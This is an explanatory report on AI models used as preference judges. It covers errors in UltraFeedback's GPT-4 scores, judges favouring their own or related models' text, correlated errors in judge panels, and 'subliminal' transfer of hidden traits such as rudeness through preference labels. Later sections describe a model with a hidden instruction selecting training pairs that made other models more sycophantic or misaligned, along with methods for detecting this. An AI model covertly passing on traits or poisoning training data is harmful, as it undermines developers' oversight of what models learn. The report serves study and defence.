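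PADMÉ has one check that relies on neither people nor judges, a program that verifies whether the agent completed the customer's task. In the 329 pairs about resolving the customer's problem, the better-instructed agent did better on this check in 49, worse in 9, and tied in the rest. The check therefore agreed with the label in 84% of the pairs where the agents' results differed, but they differed in fewer than a fifth of the 329 pairs.

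### The error in UltraFeedback's scores

Agreement statistics would probably not have revealed UltraFeedback's best-known problem. In 2023 a team at Hugging Face used the dataset to train Zephyr-7B-beta with DPO. For each prompt, they took the response with the highest overall GPT-4 score as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. GPT-4 had given these overall scores with its critiques.

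Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found the error while preparing the same data for its own model. Its staff sorted the pairs by the chosen response's score and noticed bad responses with a 10, the highest possible score. GPT-4's written critiques of those responses were very negative. Argilla identified hundreds of such cases, reported the bug and soon had a list of about 2,000.

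Two thousand faulty scores would be less than 1% of the total. But each of Zephyr's pairs used the highest-scoring of four responses as the chosen response, so a bad response with a score of 10 would nearly always be chosen. If each faulty score belonged to a different prompt, about 3% of the pairs would have trained the model towards a bad response.

Instead of waiting for the overall scores to be repaired, Argilla ranked the responses by the average of their four aspect ratings. This changed the chosen response in about half of the pairs. Wu attributes the change to correcting the ratings, but 2,000 faulty scores could explain only a small part of it. Most of it must come from replacing the judge's overall scores with an average of the same judge's aspect ratings.

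GPT-4's two scoring methods picked the same winner from four responses about half the time, compared with a quarter by chance. This agreement rate is an informal measure of GPT-4's reliability. Some of the mismatches may be arbitrary, because two responses to a prompt can easily tie.

Averaging the aspect scores also settles conflicts between aspects without anyone deciding how. Suppose a fluent but false answer scores 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 3 for honesty and 1 for truthfulness. Its average is 3.5, the same as for a cautious answer with two 3s and two 4s. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) raises a related objection to the two-way version of UltraFeedback. When helpfulness conflicts with safety, choosing a single response means favouring one of them, although reasonable people might resolve the conflict differently.

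Argilla used the new pairs to train Notus-7B-v1, with the same starting model and recipe as Zephyr.

| Model | Scores used to choose responses | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Overall scores, including the faulty ones | 7.34 | 90.60% |
| Notus-7B-v1 | Average of four aspect ratings | 7.30 | 91.42% |

Changing half of the chosen responses made almost no difference to these results. AlpacaEval had 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the gap between the models could be due to chance. Both scoring methods usually paired a good response with a randomly drawn one, which may explain the small difference, since exchanging one good response for another wouldn't change much of what the model learns.

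The comparison can't isolate the effect of the error because the new labels also changed the scoring method. A third model, trained on overall scores with only the faulty ones repaired, would have isolated it. Argilla left open which kind of score would work better after a repair. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* adds that the Hugging Face team ran an experiment to validate the new pairs, but gives no results.

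Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-4's aspect ratings and another on its overall scores, mixing human-labelled datasets into the training data. The first predicted human choices 71.0% of the time on average, and the second 69.9%. Most of the gap came from the one test set with no counterpart in the training data. The researchers suggest that rating aspects separately is more precise, or that rating four responses together kept GPT-4's scoring consistent. The faulty overall scores could also have contributed, if the training data included them.

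### Judges and their relatives

GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback and was also one of the 17 models that wrote them. If four writers were drawn at random for each prompt, it would have rated its own work on about 24% of prompts, and its own or GPT-3.5 Turbo's on about 43%. Cui and colleagues didn't measure whether it favoured those responses. To show self-preference, a test has to find that a judge rates its own text higher than people do. High scores alone wouldn't be enough, since GPT-4 was probably among the best writers in the pool.

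Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) links models' preference for their own writing to their ability to recognize it. Models fine-tuned to recognize their own writing better also preferred it more strongly.

A student model trained on data from its judge may win by resembling that judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges tended to favour students trained on data from the judge itself, a model descended from it or another model in the same family. The effect was much weaker when students learned from preference pairs through DPO than when they imitated the source model's responses directly.

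Cui and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether GPT-4 favours models shaped by its own labels. They trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, and used it to train a chat model. On 266 comparisons with older OpenAI models, the chat model's average win rate was 67.3% with GPT-4 as judge, 64.3% with people and 76.1% with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A preference specific to GPT-4 can't explain Claude's higher figure, but a preference shared by model judges could. Because the opponents were also related to GPT-4, a bias towards related models could have lowered GPT-4's figure as well as raised it.

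GPT-4 and people differed more on individual sets of prompts than they did on average. On one set, GPT-4 gave the trained model 61% of the wins and people gave it 46%. On another, GPT-4 gave it 57% and people 68%. Each set had fewer than 100 comparisons, so these gaps are uncertain, but a developer who relied on GPT-4 alone could have overrated or underrated the model. AlpacaEval also used GPT-4 as its judge, so the model that had labelled the training data for Zephyr and Notus also judged their outputs.

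PADMÉ has a similar overlap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the instructions for the customer-service agents, played the agent in about a third of the final pairs and served as the second filter. As a filter, it may have readily approved qualities that its own instructions had asked for.

### Predicting how people will divide

A model judge could match the majority on every pair and still fail to predict how many people would disagree. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models with 8 to 671 billion parameters predict this disagreement. They had the models predict the share of human raters who would give a certain label, then compared the predicted spread of opinion with the real one.

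The best correlation was 0.23 on HelpSteer2 and 0.46 on a hate speech dataset. Only a few people rated each HelpSteer2 pair, so the measured spread is noisy, and even perfect predictions would have had a correlation well below 1. The low HelpSteer2 correlation still fits the earlier finding that model judges pick a winner about as readily when raters disagree as when they agree.

Ni and colleagues also selected items on which a third to a half of the raters had disagreed with the majority. On the HelpSteer2 items, the best predictions of how the raters split were off by 18 percentage points on average, whereas always predicting 50% would have been off by at most 17.

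Models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers did worse on these divided items than conventional models of the same size, beating them in only 18% of matched comparisons across the five tasks. Letting conventional models reason step by step usually helped. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single right answer may weaken a model's ability to represent several defensible answers, but they didn't test that explanation.

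Running a model judge many times and counting its answers is a poor way to estimate how much people disagree. Asking the judge directly how people would split gave estimates that tracked the spread of human opinion better in 95% of 120 comparisons.

### Panels of judges

Model labels are cheap enough that a project can use several judges and take a vote. But judges trained on similar text are likely to share many of their errors, which a vote can't remove.

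PADMÉ's filters show that a second model judge can add little. The first judge, NVIDIA's Nemotron, accepted the intended answer on 114 of the 150 human-checked pairs, including 18 on which the human majority had rejected it. gpt-oss-120b then checked the same 114 pairs. It rejected the intended answer on only 2 of those 18, and on 8 of the 96 pairs where people had supported it. It therefore accepted the intended answer at nearly the same rate whether people had disputed it (89%) or supported it (92%).

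The sample is small, and three people can be wrong, but once Nemotron had approved a pair, the verdict of a judge from a different company added almost no information about what people would say. The political study supports this, since all four models leaned in the direction the party names suggested and a vote among them would have kept the bias.

Enlarging a panel of model judges helps little when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five judges reduces error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones, and averaging a hundred is equivalent to averaging about 1.7.

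Panels are probably more useful for finding pairs that people should label, since different models disagree fairly often. Before trusting unanimous verdicts, a developer can collect human labels for a few hundred pairs and count how often two judges are both wrong. If each judge errs on 20% of pairs independently, both will be wrong on 4%, and about one in 17 of their unanimous verdicts will be wrong. If each still errs on 20% but both are wrong on 15%, one in six of their unanimous verdicts will be wrong.

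## Traits passed from a judge to a model through labels alone

The judge biases described so far depend on something a developer could find in the material the judge saw, such as a party's name, a bold heading or the order of two responses. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that labels can also pass on a preference unrelated to that material, although the effect is small and often fails to appear. For example, a developer might tell a judge to love owls and then have it compare lists of random numbers, and a model trained on the judge's labels might come to prefer owls too.

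Both build on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data seemingly unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a "student" model that came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a "teacher" model that preferred them.

That teacher wrote the training text, so every digit could carry a trace of its preference. A judge that only ranks or scores the student's own text has much less opportunity to pass on a preference.

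### Ranking lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model as student and judge. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The researchers told the judge to love cats, lions or pandas.

The researchers calculated how probable each continuation was for the judge with and without the instruction, rather than asking the judge for a verdict. The continuation whose log-probability rose most with the instruction became the chosen response, and the one whose log-probability rose least became the rejected one. The labels therefore recorded how the instruction changed the judge's predictions of digits, which judges are not ordinarily asked for.

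They trained one copy of the student on this ranking and another on the reverse. They trained a control model on pairs that a judge without the instruction had ranked by probability alone. They asked each model to pick its favourite from five animals, using 50 versions of the question, and recorded the probability of each answer. The table shows how much the probability of the judge's animal changed relative to the control, presumably in percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning used only one response from each pair, while DPO used both.

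| Training | Animal | Judge's ranking | Reversed ranking | Gap | Gap after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Cat | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 | 1.92 |
| Fine-tuning | Lion | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 | 3.72 |
| Fine-tuning | Panda | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| DPO | Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| DPO | Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| DPO | Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

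In the first round, every model moved in the expected direction. For the second round, the trained models wrote new sequences, the judge ranked them, and training continued. The gap grew with fine-tuning but shrank with DPO, so the paper's claim that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds holds for only one of the two methods.

The panda results are inconsistent. After the second round of DPO, the model trained on the judge's ranking was slightly less likely to pick the panda than the control. On just 42% of the questions, it favoured the panda more than the model trained on the reversed ranking did.

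Magistrali and colleagues describe the labels as carrying one bit per example. The judge had more influence than that because its scores also determined which two of the five continuations formed each pair. There are 20 ways to choose a winner and a loser from five, which amounts to 4.3 bits. With DPO, however, the two models trained on the same pairs with opposite labels, so the gap between them comes from the labels.

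### When the judge gives verdicts

The researchers also ran a test closer to ordinary judging, in which they showed the judge two continuations, in both orders, and asked which better reflected its "inner preferences". The judge had to choose one, though the question still wasn't about quality.

The results were mostly the opposite of what the researchers expected. When the judge had only been told to love cats, the model trained on its choices favoured cats less on all 50 questions than the reversed model did. The same happened on 88% of questions for lions and 66% for pandas. When the researchers used a judge that had acquired its preference through training, the lion and panda results went in the expected direction, but the cat results still went almost entirely the other way.

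Magistrali and colleagues conclude that verdicts transmit the trait more weakly than log-probabilities do. The cat results also cast some doubt on the main experiment, because they show that two trained models can differ on every question for reasons other than the judge passing on its preference. The paper seems to report one training run per condition, and its margins of error cover variation between 50 wordings of one question, not between training runs, so the lion's 96% win rate is less conclusive than it looks.

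### Learning from one judge's scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) ran many more repeats. They trained student models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The student writes eight responses to a prompt, and the judge scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes above-average responses more likely.

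The students wrote lists of either numbers or invented words, under rules that blocked the animals' names. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. Its score for each list was the log-probability it gave that list, so this experiment also didn't test ordinary grades.

Training on such scores changes a student in many ways unrelated to animals. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts. One student's judge preferred sloths, for example, and the other's preferred lemurs. If the first student ended up more inclined towards sloths than the second, and this recurred across enough pairs, the difference could be attributed to the judges' preferences.

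Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 settings. They excluded two because the untrained student wrote too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 is likely to be a false alarm. In all 17, the student moved in the judge's direction, and some of these settings used only numbers. A stricter correction, which allows for any dependence between the settings, left 10 even at a 10% false-discovery rate.

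The experiment didn't detect transfer in the remaining settings, but it may still have occurred. Most of these settings had between 16 and 28 pairs of students, but some had only eight, and results varied greatly from pair to pair. Kim and Choi write that a single pair of runs gives almost no information about a setting, which is another reason to be cautious about the cat, lion and panda results.

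Where transfer appeared, it was small. The ratio of the two animals' likelihoods typically differed between paired students by a factor of about 1.07. If one student were evenly divided between sloths and lemurs, the other would favour sloths by about 51.7% to 48.3%.

An intervention gives the best evidence that the judges' preferences caused the shift. In two settings, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and trained both students on the average of the two scores. The students still changed about as much overall, but the transfer disappeared. In another test, they replaced the eight scores in each group with ranks, and transfer was about as strong. The order of the responses, which is all a preference label records, was therefore enough to transfer the preference.

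### Four stages

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail.

At the emission stage, the judge's preference has to affect its scores. In 45 of the 46 settings, judges with the same animal gave more similar scores to the same lists than judges with different animals. When scoring invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. When scoring numbers, they slightly favoured larger or smaller values depending on the animal, though this was unrelated to the animal's real size. Most of these leanings remained when the judge was told to hate the animal instead of love it, so they seem to come mainly from the animal's name being in the judge's instructions rather than from anything like affection.

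Whether a judge's preference transfers depends on the student model. A model's outputs all rely on the same weights, so training it to make one list of numbers more likely also slightly changes how likely it is to name a sloth as its favourite animal. The judge's preference transfers only if the lists it favours tend to be those that, as a side effect of training, make the student more likely to name the judge's favourite animal. As with sycophancy, the change depends on a covariance, here between the judge's scores and the side effects. Across 35 settings, the measured alignment between scores and side effects had a correlation of 0.49 with the eventual transfer.

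Transfer builds up from these small pushes over 80 training steps. The student's lists change as it learns, so the alignment can grow, fade or reverse, and more training doesn't necessarily increase transfer. In one setting that Kim and Choi extended to 160 steps, the effect peaked near step 48 and had lost more than four-fifths of its size by the end.

The animal preferences rarely appeared in the last stage, behaviour. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings. Choices moved towards the judge's animal in two of them, by about 1 and 2 percentage points between paired students, and away from it in another. None of these changes was significant after correction for the number of tests. One reason the preferences rarely affected behaviour is that a shift may affect some forms of a word but not others. In one setting, the shift included the capitalized singular that students used when they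 answered directly, but in another setting with a larger overall shift, it did not.

### Judges from other models

Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 settings where the judge and student came from different model families, although the judge's preference still showed in its scores and the student still changed during training. They also detected none with 8-billion-parameter judges in eight settings that had previously shown transfer, even when the larger judge came from the student's own family.

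Absorption explains this. A different model told to love sloths also leans towards certain lists, but mostly not the ones the student's own judge leans towards. The correlation between the two judges' leanings was at most 0.12, so few of the lists the different model favoured had the necessary side effects on the student.

These tests used only eight pairs of students per setting, while every setting with confirmed transfer had at least 16, so the average over all settings is more informative than the count of zero. That average was 0.002 with the other family's judges (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.005) and 0.016 with the students' own judges. The other family's judges could still have a small effect, but it would be at most about a third as large as that of the students' own judges.

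### Rude and harsh judges

A preference for sloths is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with pairs of judges in which one liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers and the other liked polite, gentle or neutral ones. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers, and the rules blocked the words for both traits. There were 12 settings with 40 pairs of students each.

At the end of training, six settings showed a clear shift, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. Seven settings showed a shift at some point in training, and in four of those the student's answers about its own manner also shifted. A judge that liked harshness produced the largest final shift, and its student became more likely to describe itself as harsh. The student's answers about its own manner also shifted in the rudeness setting.

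Kim and Choi call this a safety risk. It is a reason for concern, since nobody asked for these traits and the training text didn't mention them. But the measured effect on the students' choices was at most one percentage point, and those choices were inferred from the probabilities of answers to questions about the students themselves, such as how they reply. A model that is slightly more likely to call itself harsh may not treat users more harshly, and the experiment didn't test the students' behavior in conversation. The students were also far smaller than leading models, and these results don't show whether the effect grows or shrinks with size.

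### Why agreement statistics miss it

A judge that passes on a trait in this way can be perfectly reliable. It computes the same log-probability for a given list every time, so Krippendorff's alpha across runs is 1. The unwanted leanings are also stable across judges fine-tuned for the same animal. When Kim and Choi fine-tuned eight judges for each animal, differences between animals accounted for about 98% of the variation in the judges' number-related leanings.

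Comparing two judges might not help either. In Kim and Choi's experiment, the part of the score that differed between paired judges made up only a few per cent of its variance. Suppose this part makes up 3% and is unrelated to the rest, and that all scores are normally distributed. The sloth judge's and lemur judge's scores then correlate at 0.94, and the two judges agree on which of two lists is better 89% of the time. The shortcut for two-way choices gives an alpha of 0.78, far above the human values in the earlier table. The remaining disagreements would look like close calls.

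Reading the labelled text usually doesn't reveal the trait. None of the 2.6 million number lists that Kim and Choi recorded contained an animal's name. The lists of invented words contained a clue in one setting, where up to 18% of the student's early lists included words such as "squishy" and "slithery", which the judge that preferred slugs favoured. The other settings where the trait transferred had no such clue.

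Models don't seem to be better at identifying these traits from the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of numbers from a teacher that preferred a particular animal. GPT-5.4-mini could try many times to propose an instruction that would explain the numbers, and it got feedback on how well each one fitted. In 20 runs, it never named the animal.

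### Finding a hidden trait before training

Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method that searches directly for the hidden instruction. It keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the system prompt that makes the training data most probable. The search starts with a prompt made of numbers rather than words, because numbers are easier to optimize. The model then puts this prompt into words, and SALVE keeps the sentences that best fit the data. On number sequences from teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced a readable prompt that named the right animal.

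The method also worked on some real preference data. A model with a hidden instruction selected which pairs to keep from a public dataset, without changing any text or label. DPO on the selected pairs made five models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on a random selection did. SALVE recovered a recognizable description of the trait in at least one of three attempts for almost every model, and it rarely produced a false positive on the random selection. It missed the trait in some attempts, and one recovered prompt included unrelated remarks about carbohydrates.

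Hu and colleagues tested only datasets they had built to contain a hidden trait. In ordinary preference data, a single recovered prompt might describe only the strongest pattern, such as a preference for long answers. The method also needs an existing dataset, whereas in GRPO the student writes its training text during training. A developer could save the early responses and their scores and examine those, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

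A trait can be present in the data without affecting the model. SALVE often recovered the animal from data that had no visible effect on a student trained in the usual way, and students did show the preference after some changes to the training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that learning a trait from a teacher's numbers depended on using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect vanished with full training, and mostly vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. The experiments didn't involve judges, so they don't show that full training would block a trait carried by labels. Still, the absence of a visible effect on one student is weak evidence that the same data is safe for another.

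Kim and Choi propose checking the judge instead. Before training, a developer collects some of the student's responses and has the judge score them under a named disposition and its opposite. The developer then measures whether the scores differ and whether the differences align with the student's own tendencies. In the 12 settings with rude, harsh or persuasive judges, the three with the weakest alignment showed no transfer. In the other nine, transfer started in the predicted direction, though it later reversed in two of them.

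The check was less useful for predicting whether a given animal setting would show transfer. A classifier based on alignment was right 57% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting "no transfer". The check also covers only dispositions the developer thinks to name.

### Reducing the risk

Several common precautions don't stop a judge's traits from passing to the model. The traits still transferred when training included the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and also when Kim and Choi subtracted the starting model's own score from the judge's.

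Transfer was much weaker between model families, so using a judge from a different family looks more promising. But preference pairs selected by one model also affected unrelated models. Developers who filter their data with a model therefore can't assume that using one from a different family protects the model they are training.

A panel of judges might work better against this kind of transfer than against ordinary judge biases, because the leanings behind the transfer differ greatly between models. If four judges had unrelated leanings of equal size, averaging their scores would cut each leaning's contribution to a quarter. The intervention that removed transfer averaged two judges, but the researchers had chosen opposite preferences for them. A trait that all the judges shared could still pass to the model.

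Asking judges for reasoned verdicts on quality, instead of using their log-probabilities, may also reduce how much of their traits passes to the model, given how poorly the cat, lion and panda preferences passed through explicit choices. However, that experiment was small, and its judges chose between number lists rather than explaining which of two real answers was better.

Developers can also test the finished model for unwanted traits by comparing it with a version trained under a different judge. These tests should measure the probabilities of possible answers as well as sampling answers, because a shift of the size seen in these experiments would rarely change what the model writes.
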